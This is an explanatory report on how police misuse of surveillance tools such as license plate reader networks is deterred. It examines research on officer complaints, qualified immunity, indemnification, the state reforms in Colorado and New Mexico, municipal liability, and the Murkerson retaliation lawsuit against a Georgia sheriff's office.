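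The worst 1 percent of officers had almost five times as many payouts as the average officer, and those payouts cost the city about four times as much. Among the 80 percent with the best records, complaints did not predict lawsuits. Officers who changed districts kept their complaint rates, which counts against the argument, often made by police organizations, that complaints merely reflect hard work in dangerous districts. Officers with many civilian complaints also drew more reports from their own supervisors, which hard work would not explain.

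Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, simulated removing a small number of officers and found small gains, although these figures seem to suggest large ones. They ranked Chicago officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by their complaints in the first 18 months, when the department can dismiss recruits most easily. They then replaced the officers with the most complaints with others from the middle of the ranking and counted the complaints avoided over the next ten years. They repeated this with a five-year trial period. The last row of the table uses the 2019 study's estimate instead.

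| Officers replaced | Basis for choosing them | Outcome | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% of recruits | Complaints in first 18 months | Force complaints over 10 years | 2% |
| Top 10% of recruits | Complaints in first 18 months | Force complaints over 10 years | 6% |
| Top 5% of recruits | Force complaints in first 5 years | Force complaints over 6.5 years | Just over 10% |
| Worst 1% of all officers | Adjusted complaint record | Lawsuit payouts, 2009–2014 | About 2% |

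The 2 percent in the last row comes from *Predicting Police Misconduct* (2018), a brief by the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. It estimated that replacing the worst 1 percent of officers would save more than $6 million. Chicago was paying nearly $50 million a year in police misconduct cases, or about $300 million over the six years.

Both studies can be right, because Rozema and Schanzenbach measured how much riskier the worst officers are, while Chalfin and Kaplan measured how much of the total those officers cause. If 1 percent of officers have five times the average number of payouts, they account for only about 5 percent of all payouts. Replacing them would save the city less than that, because their replacements would generate some payouts too. The Northwestern brief's own figures do not support its claim that 1 to 5 percent of officers are involved in most of Chicago's misconduct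 cases.

Ranking officers by complaints can make misconduct look more concentrated than it is. Chalfin and Kaplan give the example of a city with 1,000 officers and five serious complaints. Even if the complaints fell on officers at random, at most 0.5 percent of officers would account for all of them. In Chicago, 11,283 officers drew 2,566 force complaints over five years, and the top 2 percent of officers accounted for 26 percent of the complaints. When Chalfin and Kaplan assigned the same number of complaints at random, the top 2 percent still accounted for 18 percent.

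Better prediction makes firing high-risk officers more effective, but not enough to solve the problem. Stoddard and colleagues trained a machine learning model on Chicago officers' complaints, arrests, uses of force, attendance and assignments. The 1 percent of officers with the highest predicted risk were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to have a sustained on-duty complaint in the next two years. Yet the top 5 percent included only 22 percent of the officers who went on to have one. Epidemiologists call this the prevention paradox, in which a large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk.

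Replacing that top 5 percent with average officers would prevent at most about 18 percent of the cases. It would also require removing about 600 people, while Chicago fires fewer than 0.2 percent of its officers a year, or about 25. Most of the 600 would have done nothing further. Even in the top 1 percent, only 12 percent had a sustained on-duty complaint in the following two years, so firing all 120 would remove about 105 officers who had none. A department could hardly defend those firings before an arbitrator. Training or closer supervision is easier to justify based on a prediction. Stoddard and colleagues calculate that giving the officers with the most past complaints a program that cut misconduct by 20 percent would save the government more than it cost.

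These estimates measure only incapacitation. Chalfin and Kaplan say their simulation leaves out deterrence and changes in a department's culture, which they expect to matter more. Sierra-Arévalo and Papachristos (2021) responded to the simulation in *Bad apples and incredible certitude*. Schanzenbach cites a network study, coauthored by Papachristos, which found that officers' ties to one another play an important role in the emergence of misconduct. If misconduct spreads between colleagues, removing one officer also prevents some misconduct by others, and the simulation underestimates the gains. Chalfin and Kaplan's 6 percent would then be a minimum, but nobody knows how much larger the true effect is.

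### What carries over to misuse of AI tools

The finding about sustained complaints applies only to employees who keep their jobs. Most of the officers on the Institute for Justice's stalking list were removed or left, so whether the penalty changed their behavior no longer matters much to their departments. It matters more for lesser violations, such as the searches without a case number in Alexandria. For those, a recorded finding and a note in the personnel file might be enough to change behavior, if officers care about promotion as much as the Chicago study suggests.

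A department could use search logs to measure whether discipline deters the officers who receive it, without waiting for complaints. It could compare each disciplined officer's searches before and after the finding with those of similar officers over the same months.

The closest match to the Chicago union's letter would be a notice telling colleagues that someone will now read the log. Such a notice costs almost nothing and punishes nobody. If the pattern that Ba and colleagues found holds, the notice would do more to stop an officer who looks up a neighbor out of curiosity than one who is obsessed with a former partner. A department could check whether the notice works by counting repeated searches for the same plate before and after it. Counting vague reasons would be less useful, because officers may learn to type better ones.

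The Los Angeles problem could also recur. An audit covers the searches officers ran but not the ones they should have run, so a nervous officer may skip a legitimate search for a stolen car. A department should therefore track total searches and stolen cars recovered, as well as suspicious entries.

Removal can prevent more incidents of deliberate searching than of force complaints, because a single officer can run thousands of searches. If the officer in Katy, Texas, spread his alleged searches evenly over the 11 months, cutting off his login after the first week would have prevented about 98 percent of them, though he might still have followed the woman he was allegedly tracking by other means. The number of victims spared would be much smaller than the number of searches prevented, since most of these officers followed only one or a few people.

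Predicting who will misuse the system before their first search is much less promising. Misuse of Flock looks extremely concentrated because only 46 of its 140,000 users, about 0.03 percent, have been accused or charged. If a model could predict this kind of abuse as well as the Chicago model predicts on-duty misconduct, the 1,400 users it ranked riskiest, the top 1 percent, would include about three of those 46 officers. Even if the true number of abusers were ten times higher, about 1,370 of the 1,400 would be innocent.

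Careless use is spread across many people, and its repetition is not visible. It may resemble biased ticketing more than stalking. Schanzenbach cites a study by Goncalves and Mello in which as many as 42 percent of officers discriminated to some degree when writing tickets. Suppose 500 officers in a department routinely act on license plate alerts without confirming them, each does so 20 times a year, and one unconfirmed alert in 2,000 leads to a wrongful stop. The department would have about five wrongful stops a year, almost certainly by five different officers with clean records. Firing all five would prevent about one wrongful stop every 20 years, because the other 495 would still skip the check.

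Discipline could still deter those 495 if they believed they would be punished for skipping a check. But a skipped check that does no harm usually produces no complaint and may leave nothing in the log, so only the few officers whose skipped checks caused harm would be punished. To deter the rest, the department would have to catch the harmless cases too, for example by reviewing a random sample of stops to see whether the officer had confirmed the plate.

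## Why officers rarely pay damages themselves

An officer who misuses a tool can face a lawsuit from the victim as well as discipline. A jury can award more than the officer will earn in a career, but officers almost never pay these damages themselves. Qualified immunity blocks some suits, and when a suit succeeds, the employer nearly always pays on the officer's behalf, a practice called indemnification.

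### Suing an officer under Section 1983

Congress passed Section 1983 in 1871 as part of the Ku Klux Klan Act, when Southern courts and sheriffs were failing to protect Black citizens. It applies to officials who act "under color of" state law, meaning with the authority of their job. Plaintiffs rarely used it until 1961, when the Supreme Court sided with a Chicago man whose home thirteen policemen had ransacked without a warrant. The Court held that officers act under color of law even when they abuse their power, if they have that power only because of their office (Cowperthwaite 2024, *Searching for Judges Who Hear*).

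An off-duty officer who searches the Flock network from home should meet this test, because only his department login makes the search possible. If he then drives to his ex-girlfriend's house in his own car and shouts at her, a court may treat that as private conduct, in which case she would have to sue him under state law. The city is liable only for its own policies and customs, so a victim usually has to sue the officer.

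The officer can then claim qualified immunity. This defense, which the Supreme Court introduced in 1967, originally protected officers who had acted in good faith. In 1982 the Court dropped the good-faith test and asked instead whether the officer had violated a "clearly established" right that a reasonable person would have known about. Later rulings made this harder for plaintiffs to show by requiring that earlier cases put the matter "beyond debate" and that judges look for a case with similar facts. A general rule, such as the ban on unreasonable searches, is not enough.

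In *Jiron v. Roth*, two officers went to a New Mexico woman's apartment at 1 a.m. to check on a child's welfare, and she later sued them. The judge ruled that immunity protected them from her free speech claim because no earlier authority had put them on notice that their specific conduct in that context violated the First Amendment, but let some of her other federal claims go forward. By contrast, a federal appeals court refused immunity to an officer who had arrested a journalist for filming a story about an oil refinery. *Biden Judge Rejects Police Claim of Qualified Immunity*, a commentary by the advocacy group People For the American Way, notes that the decision is now a precedent in six western states.

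### New tools and missing precedents

The test favors people who use new tools. A victim seeking damages from an officer who tracked her with license plate readers must first persuade a judge that looking up a car's past locations can be an unconstitutional search, even though anyone can see a plate on a public road. Even if the judge agrees, the officer may owe nothing because no court with authority over that department had yet ruled on a similar search.

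A man wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match would start with a stronger case, because the rule that an arrest needs probable cause is long established. But the officer could argue that no court had decided whether a match of that quality from that kind of software amounts to probable cause.

Since 2009 the Supreme Court has allowed judges to grant immunity without deciding whether the officer violated a right. When they do, the next victim of the same tool also has no precedent to cite, and departments may have replaced the tool by the time courts settle the law on it.

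Since 1982, the test for immunity has mostly ignored what the officer was thinking. Breaking a department rule, or even a state criminal law, is also not the same as violating a clearly established constitutional right. Still, the Supreme Court has described immunity as protecting everyone except "the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law". An officer who stalks an ex-girlfriend seems to fall in the second group, and the Menasha officer even told investigators he knew his searches were wrong. A judge could also find the abuse too obvious to need a precedent, as the Supreme Court did in 2002 with prison guards who had handcuffed a man to a hitching post.

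### How often immunity ends a case

Although qualified immunity is a strong defense, it formally ends very few suits against the police. In *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017), Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, read the dockets of 1,183 Section 1983 cases against police in five federal court districts. Plaintiffs had filed them in 2011 and 2012, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell. Officers could have raised immunity in 979 of the cases, and it ended 38 of those, or 3.9 percent. Of all 1,183 cases, judges dismissed 0.6 percent on immunity grounds at the outset and 2.6 percent at summary judgment, which usually comes after the two sides have exchanged evidence and before trial.

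Earlier researchers counted rulings on immunity rather than cases. Judges had denied it in only 14 to 32 percent of those rulings, which made the defense look decisive. In the dockets Schwartz studied, defendants asked for an early dismissal on immunity grounds in just 13.9 percent of the cases where they could have, and judges granted 13.6 percent of those requests in whole or in part. A successful request often ended only part of the suit, as in *Jiron*. Many cases also continued because the facts were in dispute.

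Court dockets do not record people who never sued, and Schwartz acknowledges in *Qualified Immunity's Selection Effects* (2020) that her figures left open whether qualified immunity keeps cases from being filed. In *After Qualified Immunity* (2020), she predicted that without the defense, plaintiffs would probably file more suits but succeed at about the same rate. A lawyer in El Paso, Texas, told her that many colleagues there refuse police misconduct cases, partly because the federal judges are hostile to them and partly because the city will not pay for officers sued in state court. Lawyers who are paid only if they win have even more reason to refuse a case about a camera system that no court has ruled on. The few dismissals Schwartz counted therefore probably understate how much immunity matters for new tools.

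### Who pays when the victim wins

Schwartz's earlier study, *Police Indemnification* (2014), is the main source on who pays damages. She sent public records requests to the 70 largest US law enforcement agencies and to 70 randomly selected smaller ones, asking how much they had paid in lawsuits from 2006 to 2011 and how much their officers had contributed. After more than a year, 44 large agencies and 37 smaller ones had given her usable answers. Together they employed about a fifth of the country's officers.

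| | 44 large agencies | 37 smaller agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that ended with money for the plaintiff | About 9,225 | At least 183 |
| Total paid | About $735 million | At least $9.4 million |
| Cases in which an officer had to contribute | 37 to 39 (0.41%) | 0 |
| Officers' share of the money | $151,300 to $171,300 (0.02%) | $0 |

In the large agencies, the average successful civil rights case cost the government about $80,000 and the officers $16 to $19. The figures for smaller agencies cover all types of suits.

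Almost all the officers who contributed worked in New York City, where 35 of them owed between $250 and $16,500, with a median of $2,125. Two Cleveland officers owed $12,000 and $25,000. Schwartz calculated that even in New York, an officer had a 1 in 308 chance of having to contribute during a twenty-year career. Thirty-nine of the large agencies, with more than 93,000 officers, required no officer to pay. Cities and unions nearly always gave officers free lawyers.

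The data are old, and at least 19 of the 44 large agencies answered from staff members' memories. Schwartz also had to estimate the number of civil rights cases in some places. She argues that the errors would have to be tenfold or more to matter. Even with a tenfold error, officers would have contributed in only about 4 percent of the cases and paid about 0.2 percent of the money.

Rules against indemnification made little difference. El Paso told Schwartz that it never indemnifies officers, yet it paid $279,000 to settle 16 civil rights cases against them, because a small settlement costs less than continuing to pay an officer's lawyer. Juries awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish the wrongdoer, in 20 cases, and almost $4 million of these awards remained after court review. Several of the cities involved appeared to have rules against paying such awards, but New York City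 paid some of them anyway, and Las Vegas settled after the trial for a sum that replaced the jury's award. Only one officer, in Los Angeles, was left with a punitive award to pay, and the plaintiff's lawyer never tried to collect the $300 he was owed.

### Officers whom their departments fired or prosecutors charged

Even some officers who went to prison have paid nothing toward the settlements over their crimes, although some scholars had assumed that cities would stop paying for officers who had been fired or convicted. In Atlanta, officers illegally raided the home of 92-year-old Kathryn Johnston, shot her dead and planted marijuana in the house. Three went to federal prison for between five and ten years. The city paid her estate $4.9 million, and no officer contributed to that settlement, although the criminal court ordered $8,180 in restitution for her burial. An Albuquerque officer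 who raped a woman in his patrol car got fifteen years in prison but paid none of the $1 million settlement in her lawsuit.

Schwartz inferred from a national count of police prosecutions that prosecutors might have charged about 2,200 officers in the agencies she studied. Even if every officer who contributed to a settlement had been among them, fewer than 2 percent of the charged officers would have paid anything. She calls this percentage a very rough estimate, because many prosecutions may never have led to a lawsuit.

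The cases in which officers did pay look more like license plate stalking than the average case does. Ten of these 37 to 39 cases involved off-duty conduct, sexual misconduct or both. The median contribution was $5,000 for off-duty officers and $1,000 for officers whose cases involved false arrests, illegal searches or excessive force. Lawyers in New York told Schwartz that the city's comptroller, who approves settlements, pushes for a contribution when investigators have sustained a complaint, to punish the officer and warn others. Only one officer had to cover a whole settlement. He was off duty when his dog attacked the plaintiff, and the court had dismissed all claims against the city. An officer who misuses a camera system to follow an ex-girlfriend may therefore be more likely than most to owe something, but on these figures the amount would be a few thousand dollars.

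The possibility of paying damages adds almost nothing to the $5,700 expected penalty from firing in the earlier example. The $16 to $19 average includes only cases the victim won, so the expected cost of one episode of misuse would be even lower. A lawsuit can also take up an officer's time and disturb their sleep, but Schwartz cites studies in which the threat of a suit had little effect on how officers behaved.

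Indemnification protects victims. If the officer in the Albuquerque case had owed the $1 million himself, his victim would probably have received very little, because the officer was in prison.

### Cities that threaten not to pay

A city can benefit from saying that it might not indemnify an officer, even if it usually does. Schwartz found that lawyers for cities and counties used this possibility to get cheaper settlements and keep punitive damages low, and that the government then paid anyway. Suppose a victim has a 50 percent chance of winning $400,000. If the city is certain to pay, her claim is worth $200,000 on average. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the city will refuse and the officer will have no money, it is worth $140,000, so she may settle for $60,000 less. Schwartz does not claim that every city that delays its decision is bluffing. A New York City lawyer explained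 in 1994 that the city wanted to see all the evidence before committing taxpayers' money.

Some cities now refuse to pay damages for their officers. The Marshall Project's *Who Should Pay Victims of Police Misconduct?* (2025) describes a Denver case in which a jury awarded nearly $20 million to six bystanders wounded when police fired into a crowded nightlife district. Denver argued that the shooting was negligence and not a direct constitutional violation. The judge agreed, so the state law that requires cities to pay civil rights judgments did not apply and the officer alone was liable, though further litigation could change this. In Minnesota, an appeals court ruled in the same month that Minneapolis did not have to defend or indemnify five officers accused of excessive force during the 2020 protests, because their conduct amounted to "willful neglect of duty".

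Most officers are judgment-proof, meaning victims could collect little from them. They earn modest salaries, and debtor laws usually protect their homes, retirement savings and personal property. The Marshall Project notes that if more cities refuse to pay damages for their officers, the worse an officer behaves, the harder it will be for victims to collect. In an article, Schwartz described cities' threats not to pay as a bargaining tool, a way to protect budgets and a political signal. She told The Marshall Project that some places seem to be testing how far they can go to avoid paying.

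A government that refuses to indemnify an officer may still end up paying. Massachusetts declined to indemnify a state trooper who had assaulted a man outside a bar while off duty. The trooper transferred his right to demand indemnification to the man, who used it to sue the state. The state paid $580,000, and the trooper paid nothing.

License plate cases give cities good grounds for refusing to pay. A city can argue that stalking an ex-girlfriend was not part of the officer's job, and it can often support that argument with a conviction or a sustained finding against the officer. If the city wins, the victim has to collect the judgment from someone who may have just lost a job and gone to jail.

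### Two opposite reforms

Critics of qualified immunity want states to allow suits in which officers can't use it as a defense. Nielson and Walker warn in *Qualified Immunity and Federalism* (2021) that states wrote their indemnification policies assuming that immunity would limit the number of successful suits. If they are right, a state that abolished the defense might also indemnify fewer officers. Schwartz replied in *Qualified Immunity and Federalism All the Way Down* (2020) that state laws already give officials wide discretion over whom to indemnify, and that ending immunity would not ruin state and local governments.

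Colorado, Montana, Nevada and New Mexico now bar police from using qualified immunity as a defense in suits under state law, according to the Institute for Justice's *Qualified Immunity State Reforms*. Colorado and New Mexico did this by statute. Colorado's law lets people sue the officer, while New Mexico's lets them sue the public body that employs the officer.

| | Colorado (2020) | New Mexico (2021) |
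|---|---|---|
| Defendant | The individual officer | The public body only |
| Most that the officer can owe | 5% of the judgment, up to $25,000, if the employer finds bad faith | Nothing |
| Who pays the rest | The employer, unless a court has convicted the officer of a crime | The public body |
| Cap on damages per claim | Not part of the officer's 5% rule | $2.5 million, rising with inflation |

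Under Colorado's law, an officer owes a share of a judgment only if the employer decides that the officer did not act on a "good faith and reasonable belief that the action was lawful", as Amsterdam News' *Invisible Shield* (2021) reports. The share is 5% of the judgment, up to $25,000, so an officer responsible for a $5 million judgment would owe half a percent of it. If the officer cannot pay, the employer pays that share too. The employer has little reason to find against the officer, since doing so saves it at most $25,000 and may anger its officers.

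The clause would be a weak deterrent even if employers always used it. Suppose one in twenty incidents of license plate misuse led to a $250,000 judgment, and the department found bad faith in every case. The officer would owe $12,500 each time, for an expected cost of $625 per incident. That is about a ninth of the $5,700 that the threat of firing contributes in a similar example.

The law's effect on an officer's career may matter more. The state can revoke an officer's certification if a court finds the officer liable for excessive force, according to The Marshall Project's *Colorado Tries New Way to Punish Rogue Cops* (2020). Cowperthwaite contrasts two Colorado shootings. In 2014 a deputy shot Cody Cox, a drunk driver stuck in traffic, and left him quadriplegic. Cox sued in federal court and lost on qualified immunity more than six years later. In 2020 police in Glendale shot and killed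 John Pacheaco, who had fallen unconscious at the wheel. His family sued under the new state law, and the officers, who faced losing their certification and could not claim immunity, settled quickly. Two cases cannot prove that the law made the difference, and the certification rule would not apply to an officer who only ran searches.

Colorado's law does not require governments to indemnify officers convicted of a crime. Schwartz pointed out this exclusion in the magazine Inquest and wrote that she would prefer a law without it. The exclusion matters in stalking cases because more than half of the officers on the Institute for Justice's stalking list faced charges. If the same happened in Colorado, a successful prosecution could leave the victim with nobody able to pay her damages. The law also covers only police officers, so it would not apply to a dispatcher who misused the cameras.

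New Mexico's law avoids both problems because the victim sues the agency and does not have to show which employee ran a search. But the suit itself does not penalize the operator, so any deterrence has to come from the agency, which could discipline the operator or restrict access. The Institute for Justice's *Americans Deserve Their Day in Court* graded New Mexico A- and Colorado C+. It says either approach would earn an A if it covered every state and local official without qualifications.

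Under either law, a victim still has to persuade a judge that a license plate search violated the state's bill of rights. But if she does, the officer or agency can no longer win by pointing out that no court had previously ruled that such a search was unconstitutional.

### What happened after the reforms

Opponents had predicted a flood of lawsuits, higher insurance costs and a shortage of officers. Cowperthwaite expected plaintiffs in Colorado to move from federal to state courts, but when he examined filings against police officers from 2018 to 2023, he found that they kept suing in federal court. His possible explanations include lawyers' habits, the wave of cases from the 2020 protests, and Colorado's law not allowing suits against the city itself.

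The broader test is *Watching the Sky Not Fall*, by the law professors Reinert, Schwartz and Pfander. They sent public records requests to police agencies in Colorado and New Mexico, and in Utah and Washington, which had made no similar change. They asked about lawsuit filings, payouts, insurance premiums and employee turnover before and after the reforms. A rise in premiums in all four states, for example, would be little evidence about the effect of immunity. They found no significant increase in any of the four measures, and wrote that the data showed "remarkable stability". Schwartz's own prediction of more lawsuits did not come true either, at least in these two states.

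The researchers caution that their study is preliminary. *New Mexico counties cite rising costs from Civil Rights Act* (Bates, 2026) reports that the data cover 2017 to 2023 and that only 55 percent of the New Mexico agencies answered questions about premiums and judgments. Serious cases can take years to settle, so the most expensive claims under the 2021 Civil Rights Act might not appear in payouts before 2024.

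In New Mexico, by contrast, where most counties insure themselves through a shared pool, the counties' contributions for law enforcement claims rose from $16.6 million in 2020 to $34.4 million in 2026. The pool's risk management director, Grace Philips, told Bates that the number of civil rights claims had stayed about the same but settlements had grown much larger. Claims cost the pool $10.9 million in 2020, $20.7 million in 2021 and $32.6 million in 2022.

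The timing fits the counties' account. The law took effect in July 2021. If it had tripled the cost of claims from the 2020 level starting that month, and the figures are grouped by the year of the incident, the totals would have been about $21.8 million for 2021 and $32.7 million for 2022, close to the actual totals. But 2020 was a pandemic year and may be a poor baseline, and something else may have changed at about the same time. Laura Ives, a civil rights lawyer who had advocated for the law, pointed to a rise in deaths at the Albuquerque jail over the same period.

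Bates reports in *Counties raise alarm over Civil Rights Act costs; lawyers defend it* that by August 2026 the pool put its payments in cases with claims under the state law at about $30 million, including legal costs. This averages about $6 million a year, a third of the $17.8 million rise in annual contributions. The comparison is rough because recent claims are still open and insurers collect money before they pay it out. The state law also didn't add the full $30 million, since some of these victims could have won money under federal law anyway. The association says it deducted about $10 million to account for federal claims, but Ives said she would need more information to judge whether it did so correctly.

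Brian Egolf, who co-sponsored the law and now represents plaintiffs, said that judging it only by premiums ignores its purpose, and that local governments would do better to invest in training and oversight. Philips replied that counties may have to cut prevention training to pay for claims. *Civil Rights Act leading to higher insurance premiums, officials say*, in The Santa Fe New Mexican, reported a cap of $2 million. The cap has since risen to $2.5 million, but the pool generally covers only $2 million per claim. Philips said a county may therefore settle a case it could win, because it would have to pay anything above $2 million itself.

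Both sides could be partly right. The professors' sample may have missed the counties with the largest increases, while the counties' evidence includes no comparison state. Reinert told Bates that looking at one state alone probably cannot separate the effect of the law from everything else that changes the cost of lawsuits. Premiums and claims from Utah's or Washington's counties over the same years, up to 2026, would do much to settle the dispute.

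The figures on claims, payouts and turnover do not show whether officers behaved any better, because neither the professors nor the counties measured misconduct. Filings and payouts depend on how often officers violate someone's rights, but also on how many victims sue and how much each case is worth. Philips's steady number of claims could mean that nothing changed, or that officers violated fewer people's rights while a larger share of the victims sued. Officers did not quit in large numbers, which may reassure chiefs, but they may have stayed because the laws gave them little to fear.

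## Whether lawsuits, insurers and court orders change police departments

Officers almost never pay damages themselves, so a lawsuit can reduce misuse mainly by putting pressure on the employer. This requires that the victim have a claim the city must pay, and that the loss matter to someone who can restrict logins, read the search log or fire the offender.

### When a city is liable for an officer's conduct

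Until 1978 nobody could sue a city under Section 1983. When the Supreme Court let the Chicago man sue the policemen who had ransacked his home, it also ruled that he could not sue the city. It based this on the debates of 1871, when the House of Representatives rejected Senator John Sherman's proposal to make towns pay for damage by rioting mobs. The Court inferred that Congress doubted it had the power to make local governments pay damages.

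The U.S. Supreme Court changed its mind in *Monell v. Department of Social Services*, a case about New York City's social services department and school board forcing pregnant employees to take unpaid leave before they medically needed it. After rereading the debates, the Court concluded that Sherman's opponents had objected to making a town pay for riots it might have no authority to prevent, but not to making it pay for its own violations. Victims could therefore sue a city over its policies and customs, but a city would not be liable "solely because it employs a tortfeasor", meaning a person who commits a legal wrong.

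The maternity leave rule was an official policy, so the women could easily connect it to the city. Police misconduct usually violates official policy, so victims have to connect it to the city in other, harder ways.

| Route to the city's money | What the victim must show | When it could cover an officer who tracks a former partner |
|---|---|---|
| Official policy | The city adopted the rule that caused the violation | Almost never, since written policies forbid such searches |
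| Custom | The practice was so persistent and widespread that it practically had the force of law | Many officers did the same and supervisors let them |
| Decision by a final policymaker | The official with the last word on the matter made the decision | The chief or sheriff ordered the search |
| Failure to train or supervise | The city was deliberately indifferent to a known risk | The department knew of earlier cases and did nothing |

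Whichever route the victim takes, the policy or custom must also be the "moving force" behind the violation. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a single case in which prosecutors had withheld evidence from a defendant did not make a district attorney's office liable for failing to train them. A victim ordinarily needs to show a pattern of similar violations, because without one the city's leaders may not have known that their training was inadequate. The first person an officer stalks using a city's cameras will therefore usually have no claim against the city.

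Careless hiring is also hard to sue over. The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that a county was not liable for hiring a deputy with a criminal record who later injured a woman, because that kind of injury was not a plainly obvious consequence of hiring him. A victim in Menasha would likewise have to show that the harm was a plainly obvious consequence of hiring the officer whom another agency had flagged.

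Evidence that misuse was common helps both the victim and the offender. If the fired Niceville officer was right that nearly everybody there misused the cameras, he could argue that his firing was unfair, and the woman he tracked could argue that the department had a custom of misuse. A city therefore has two reasons not to want that evidence. In Braselton, the chief himself ran the searches, so his ex-girlfriend could have argued that his decisions were the town's. The town could have replied that a chief who hides his searches is violating its policy rather than setting it.

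The pattern must also consist of constitutional violations, and judges disagree about whether searching license plate data without a warrant violates the Constitution. In October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma threw out evidence from such a search, calling it "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance", as Torpey reports. But earlier that year another federal judge ruled for Norfolk, Virginia, in the Institute for Justice's suit over the city's cameras, according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*. The plaintiffs lost before trial even though the cameras were easy to attribute to the city, which had chosen to install them.

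These limits matter less when an officer makes a mistake on duty, because the victim can sue the officer and the city will almost always pay. They matter most for private abuse, where a city that refuses to indemnify the officer may owe the victim nothing.

### The Murkerson lawsuit

Tyler Murkerson, a Georgia man, alleges that sheriff's deputies tracked his car in retaliation for a lawsuit against the sheriff. Those searches would have served the office's interests and not just one deputy's private ones, which gives him an advantage over victims of stalking.

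The dispute began in February 2023, when deputies in Coweta County, near Atlanta, forced him to the ground at a gas station, used a Taser on him and arrested him. His lawyers say the deputies were enforcing a seatbelt law that does not apply on private property. By June he no longer faced any charges. He sued the sheriff and the two deputies in September 2024, and the suit ended around August 2026.

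During the suit Murkerson felt that deputies were following him. WSB-TV's *Man says sheriff's office used Flock against him in retaliation for lawsuit* (2026) reports that he typed his plate number into HaveIBeenFlocked.com "to try and put his mind at ease". The site listed five searches by the sheriff's office between May and November 2025, while the suit was pending. Each search covered the cameras of more than 6,000 agencies. The public log gave reasons for only two, "info" and "37". He says he had already stopped servicing a neighboring police department's vehicles, after six years, because he feared the deputies.

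He filed the new suit in federal court on October 8, 2026. He wants damages, the deletion of unlawfully obtained records and a system that validates the reasons for searches. He also wants to represent other people whose cars Georgia police looked up without recording an investigative reason.

Murkerson cannot rely on an official policy, since Georgia law allows officers to use plate data only for law enforcement purposes. A claim based on custom is more plausible. The complaint alleges that one of the two named employees entered "37" for most of his thousands of searches and gave a case number for only four, which anyone who read the log should have noticed. *3 Coweta sheriff's employees resign amid Flock review* (Lupiani, 2026) reports that three employees of the same office resigned in August 2026 after an internal audit flagged their use of Flock. The resignations suggest that the problem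 was wider than one or two people. But they came more than eight months after the last search of Murkerson's car, so they do not prove that the sheriff knew of the problem in 2025. The sheriff's lawyers can also present the audit as proof that the office polices itself.

Even if Murkerson proves that deputies habitually searched without giving proper reasons, he still has to connect that habit to the retaliation. Lax record-keeping made it easy to search for him, but a court might decide that it did not give anyone a motive to do so.

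Georgia law adds an obstacle for plaintiffs who sue a county over its sheriff's office, which they would not face in suing a city. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, addressed it in *Grech v. Clayton County* (2003), which also concerned a police database. In 1998 an officer stopped Brian Grech over a broken tail light and arrested him on a 1985 warrant. Grech had resolved the charges thirteen years earlier, but nobody had removed the warrant from the computer, and he spent nine hours in jail. He sued the county over the sheriff's handling of the database and the training of the sheriff's staff. The court ruled that the county could not be liable for either, because Georgia counties have no control over how their elected sheriffs enforce the law.

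Murkerson's lawyers can try to distinguish *Grech v. Clayton County, GA*. Judge Barkett accepted the result in that case on a narrower ground, and five of the other eleven judges joined all or part of her opinion. She relied on the sheriff's particular task, maintaining warrants in a database that the state had created and operated, whereas Flock is a private company's system.

Suing the sheriff as head of the office may fail for a related reason. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Andrews v. Biggers* (2021), a woman alleged that a male deputy had sexually abused her in a Georgia county jail, and that the sheriff's policy let men supervise women there without reasonable safeguards. The court held that the sheriff acted for the state when he set jail policy and therefore shared the state's immunity from such suits. Judge Robin Rosenbaum agreed only because earlier rulings bound her. She pointed out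 that sheriffs are "county officers" under Georgia's constitution, that counties fund them, and that no Georgia law makes the state pay judgments against them.

The immunity depends on what the sheriff was doing. Mathis and Buechner (2012) describe a ruling in which the same court refused it to a Georgia sheriff who had fired three employees. But if a judge decides that searching a plate database is work for the state, the county is not responsible for the sheriff, the sheriff has the state's immunity, and the state owes nothing. Murkerson could then prove that the office had a custom of improper searches and still collect nothing from any public institution. He would have only his claims against Flock and the individual employees, who can plead qualified immunity.

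He claims that Flock enabled the searches by accepting any text as a reason, without a verifiable link to an investigation. According to TechSpot's *Flock faces lawsuit after deputies allegedly used its cameras to retaliate* (2026), Flock has announced mandatory case codes and misuse detection by the end of 2026. Law Street Media counted 23 federal lawsuits against the company by late August 2026, most of them filed that year.

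As of early December 2026, no ruling on Murkerson's claims appears to be public. When he filed, no judge had approved the class action, and he had not proved any of the allegations.

A similar suit in Wisconsin has stronger evidence against the sheriff's department itself. Napoleon Jones filmed a traffic stop in May 2025 and filed a complaint against a Waukesha County deputy, after which deputies repeatedly searched for his license plate. Court records show that a lieutenant authorized the searches, according to TMJ4's *Waukesha County man gets 'Flocked' by sheriff’s dept. after filing complaint*. A supervisor's approval makes it harder to blame the searches on a rogue deputy, although a lieutenant rarely has final authority over policy.

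### Who loses money when a city pays

When a victim does get paid, the officer's department may not lose anything. Most commentators had assumed that the money came from the city's general fund, and some proposed charging police departments directly. Schwartz's *How Governments Pay* (2016) was the first national study of where the money comes from. She contacted the 140 jurisdictions from her indemnification study and got usable information from 100 of them, whose police agencies employed about a quarter of the country's officers. She gathered it through records requests and conversations with budget staff, risk managers, insurers and lawyers.

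| How the jurisdiction pays | 62 largest agencies | 38 smaller agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Central funds, with no contribution from the police | 26 | 24 |
| The police agency contributes in some way | 36 | 14 |

Exactly half of the agencies contributed, more than the common assumption implied. But Schwartz found that a contribution often did not affect what the agency could spend. Several agencies receive a separate sum for lawsuits each year. They cannot keep what they don't spend, and the city covers any costs above that sum.

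Moving lawsuit payouts into the police budget may change nothing if the city takes back any savings and covers any overrun. For example, a city might give its police department $10 million for lawsuits. If officers behave well and payouts come to $7 million, the city takes back $3 million. If payouts reach $14 million, the city adds $4 million. The department has the same amount for salaries and cars either way, so its chief has no financial reason to prefer lower payouts. To create one, reformers would have to let the department keep the savings and make it cover the overruns.

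Lawsuits often affect smaller police agencies more than larger ones, even though fewer small agencies contribute to the cost. Most small towns buy liability insurance, and an agency that pays nothing toward the premium can still lose its coverage. Some agencies have closed because they lost coverage.

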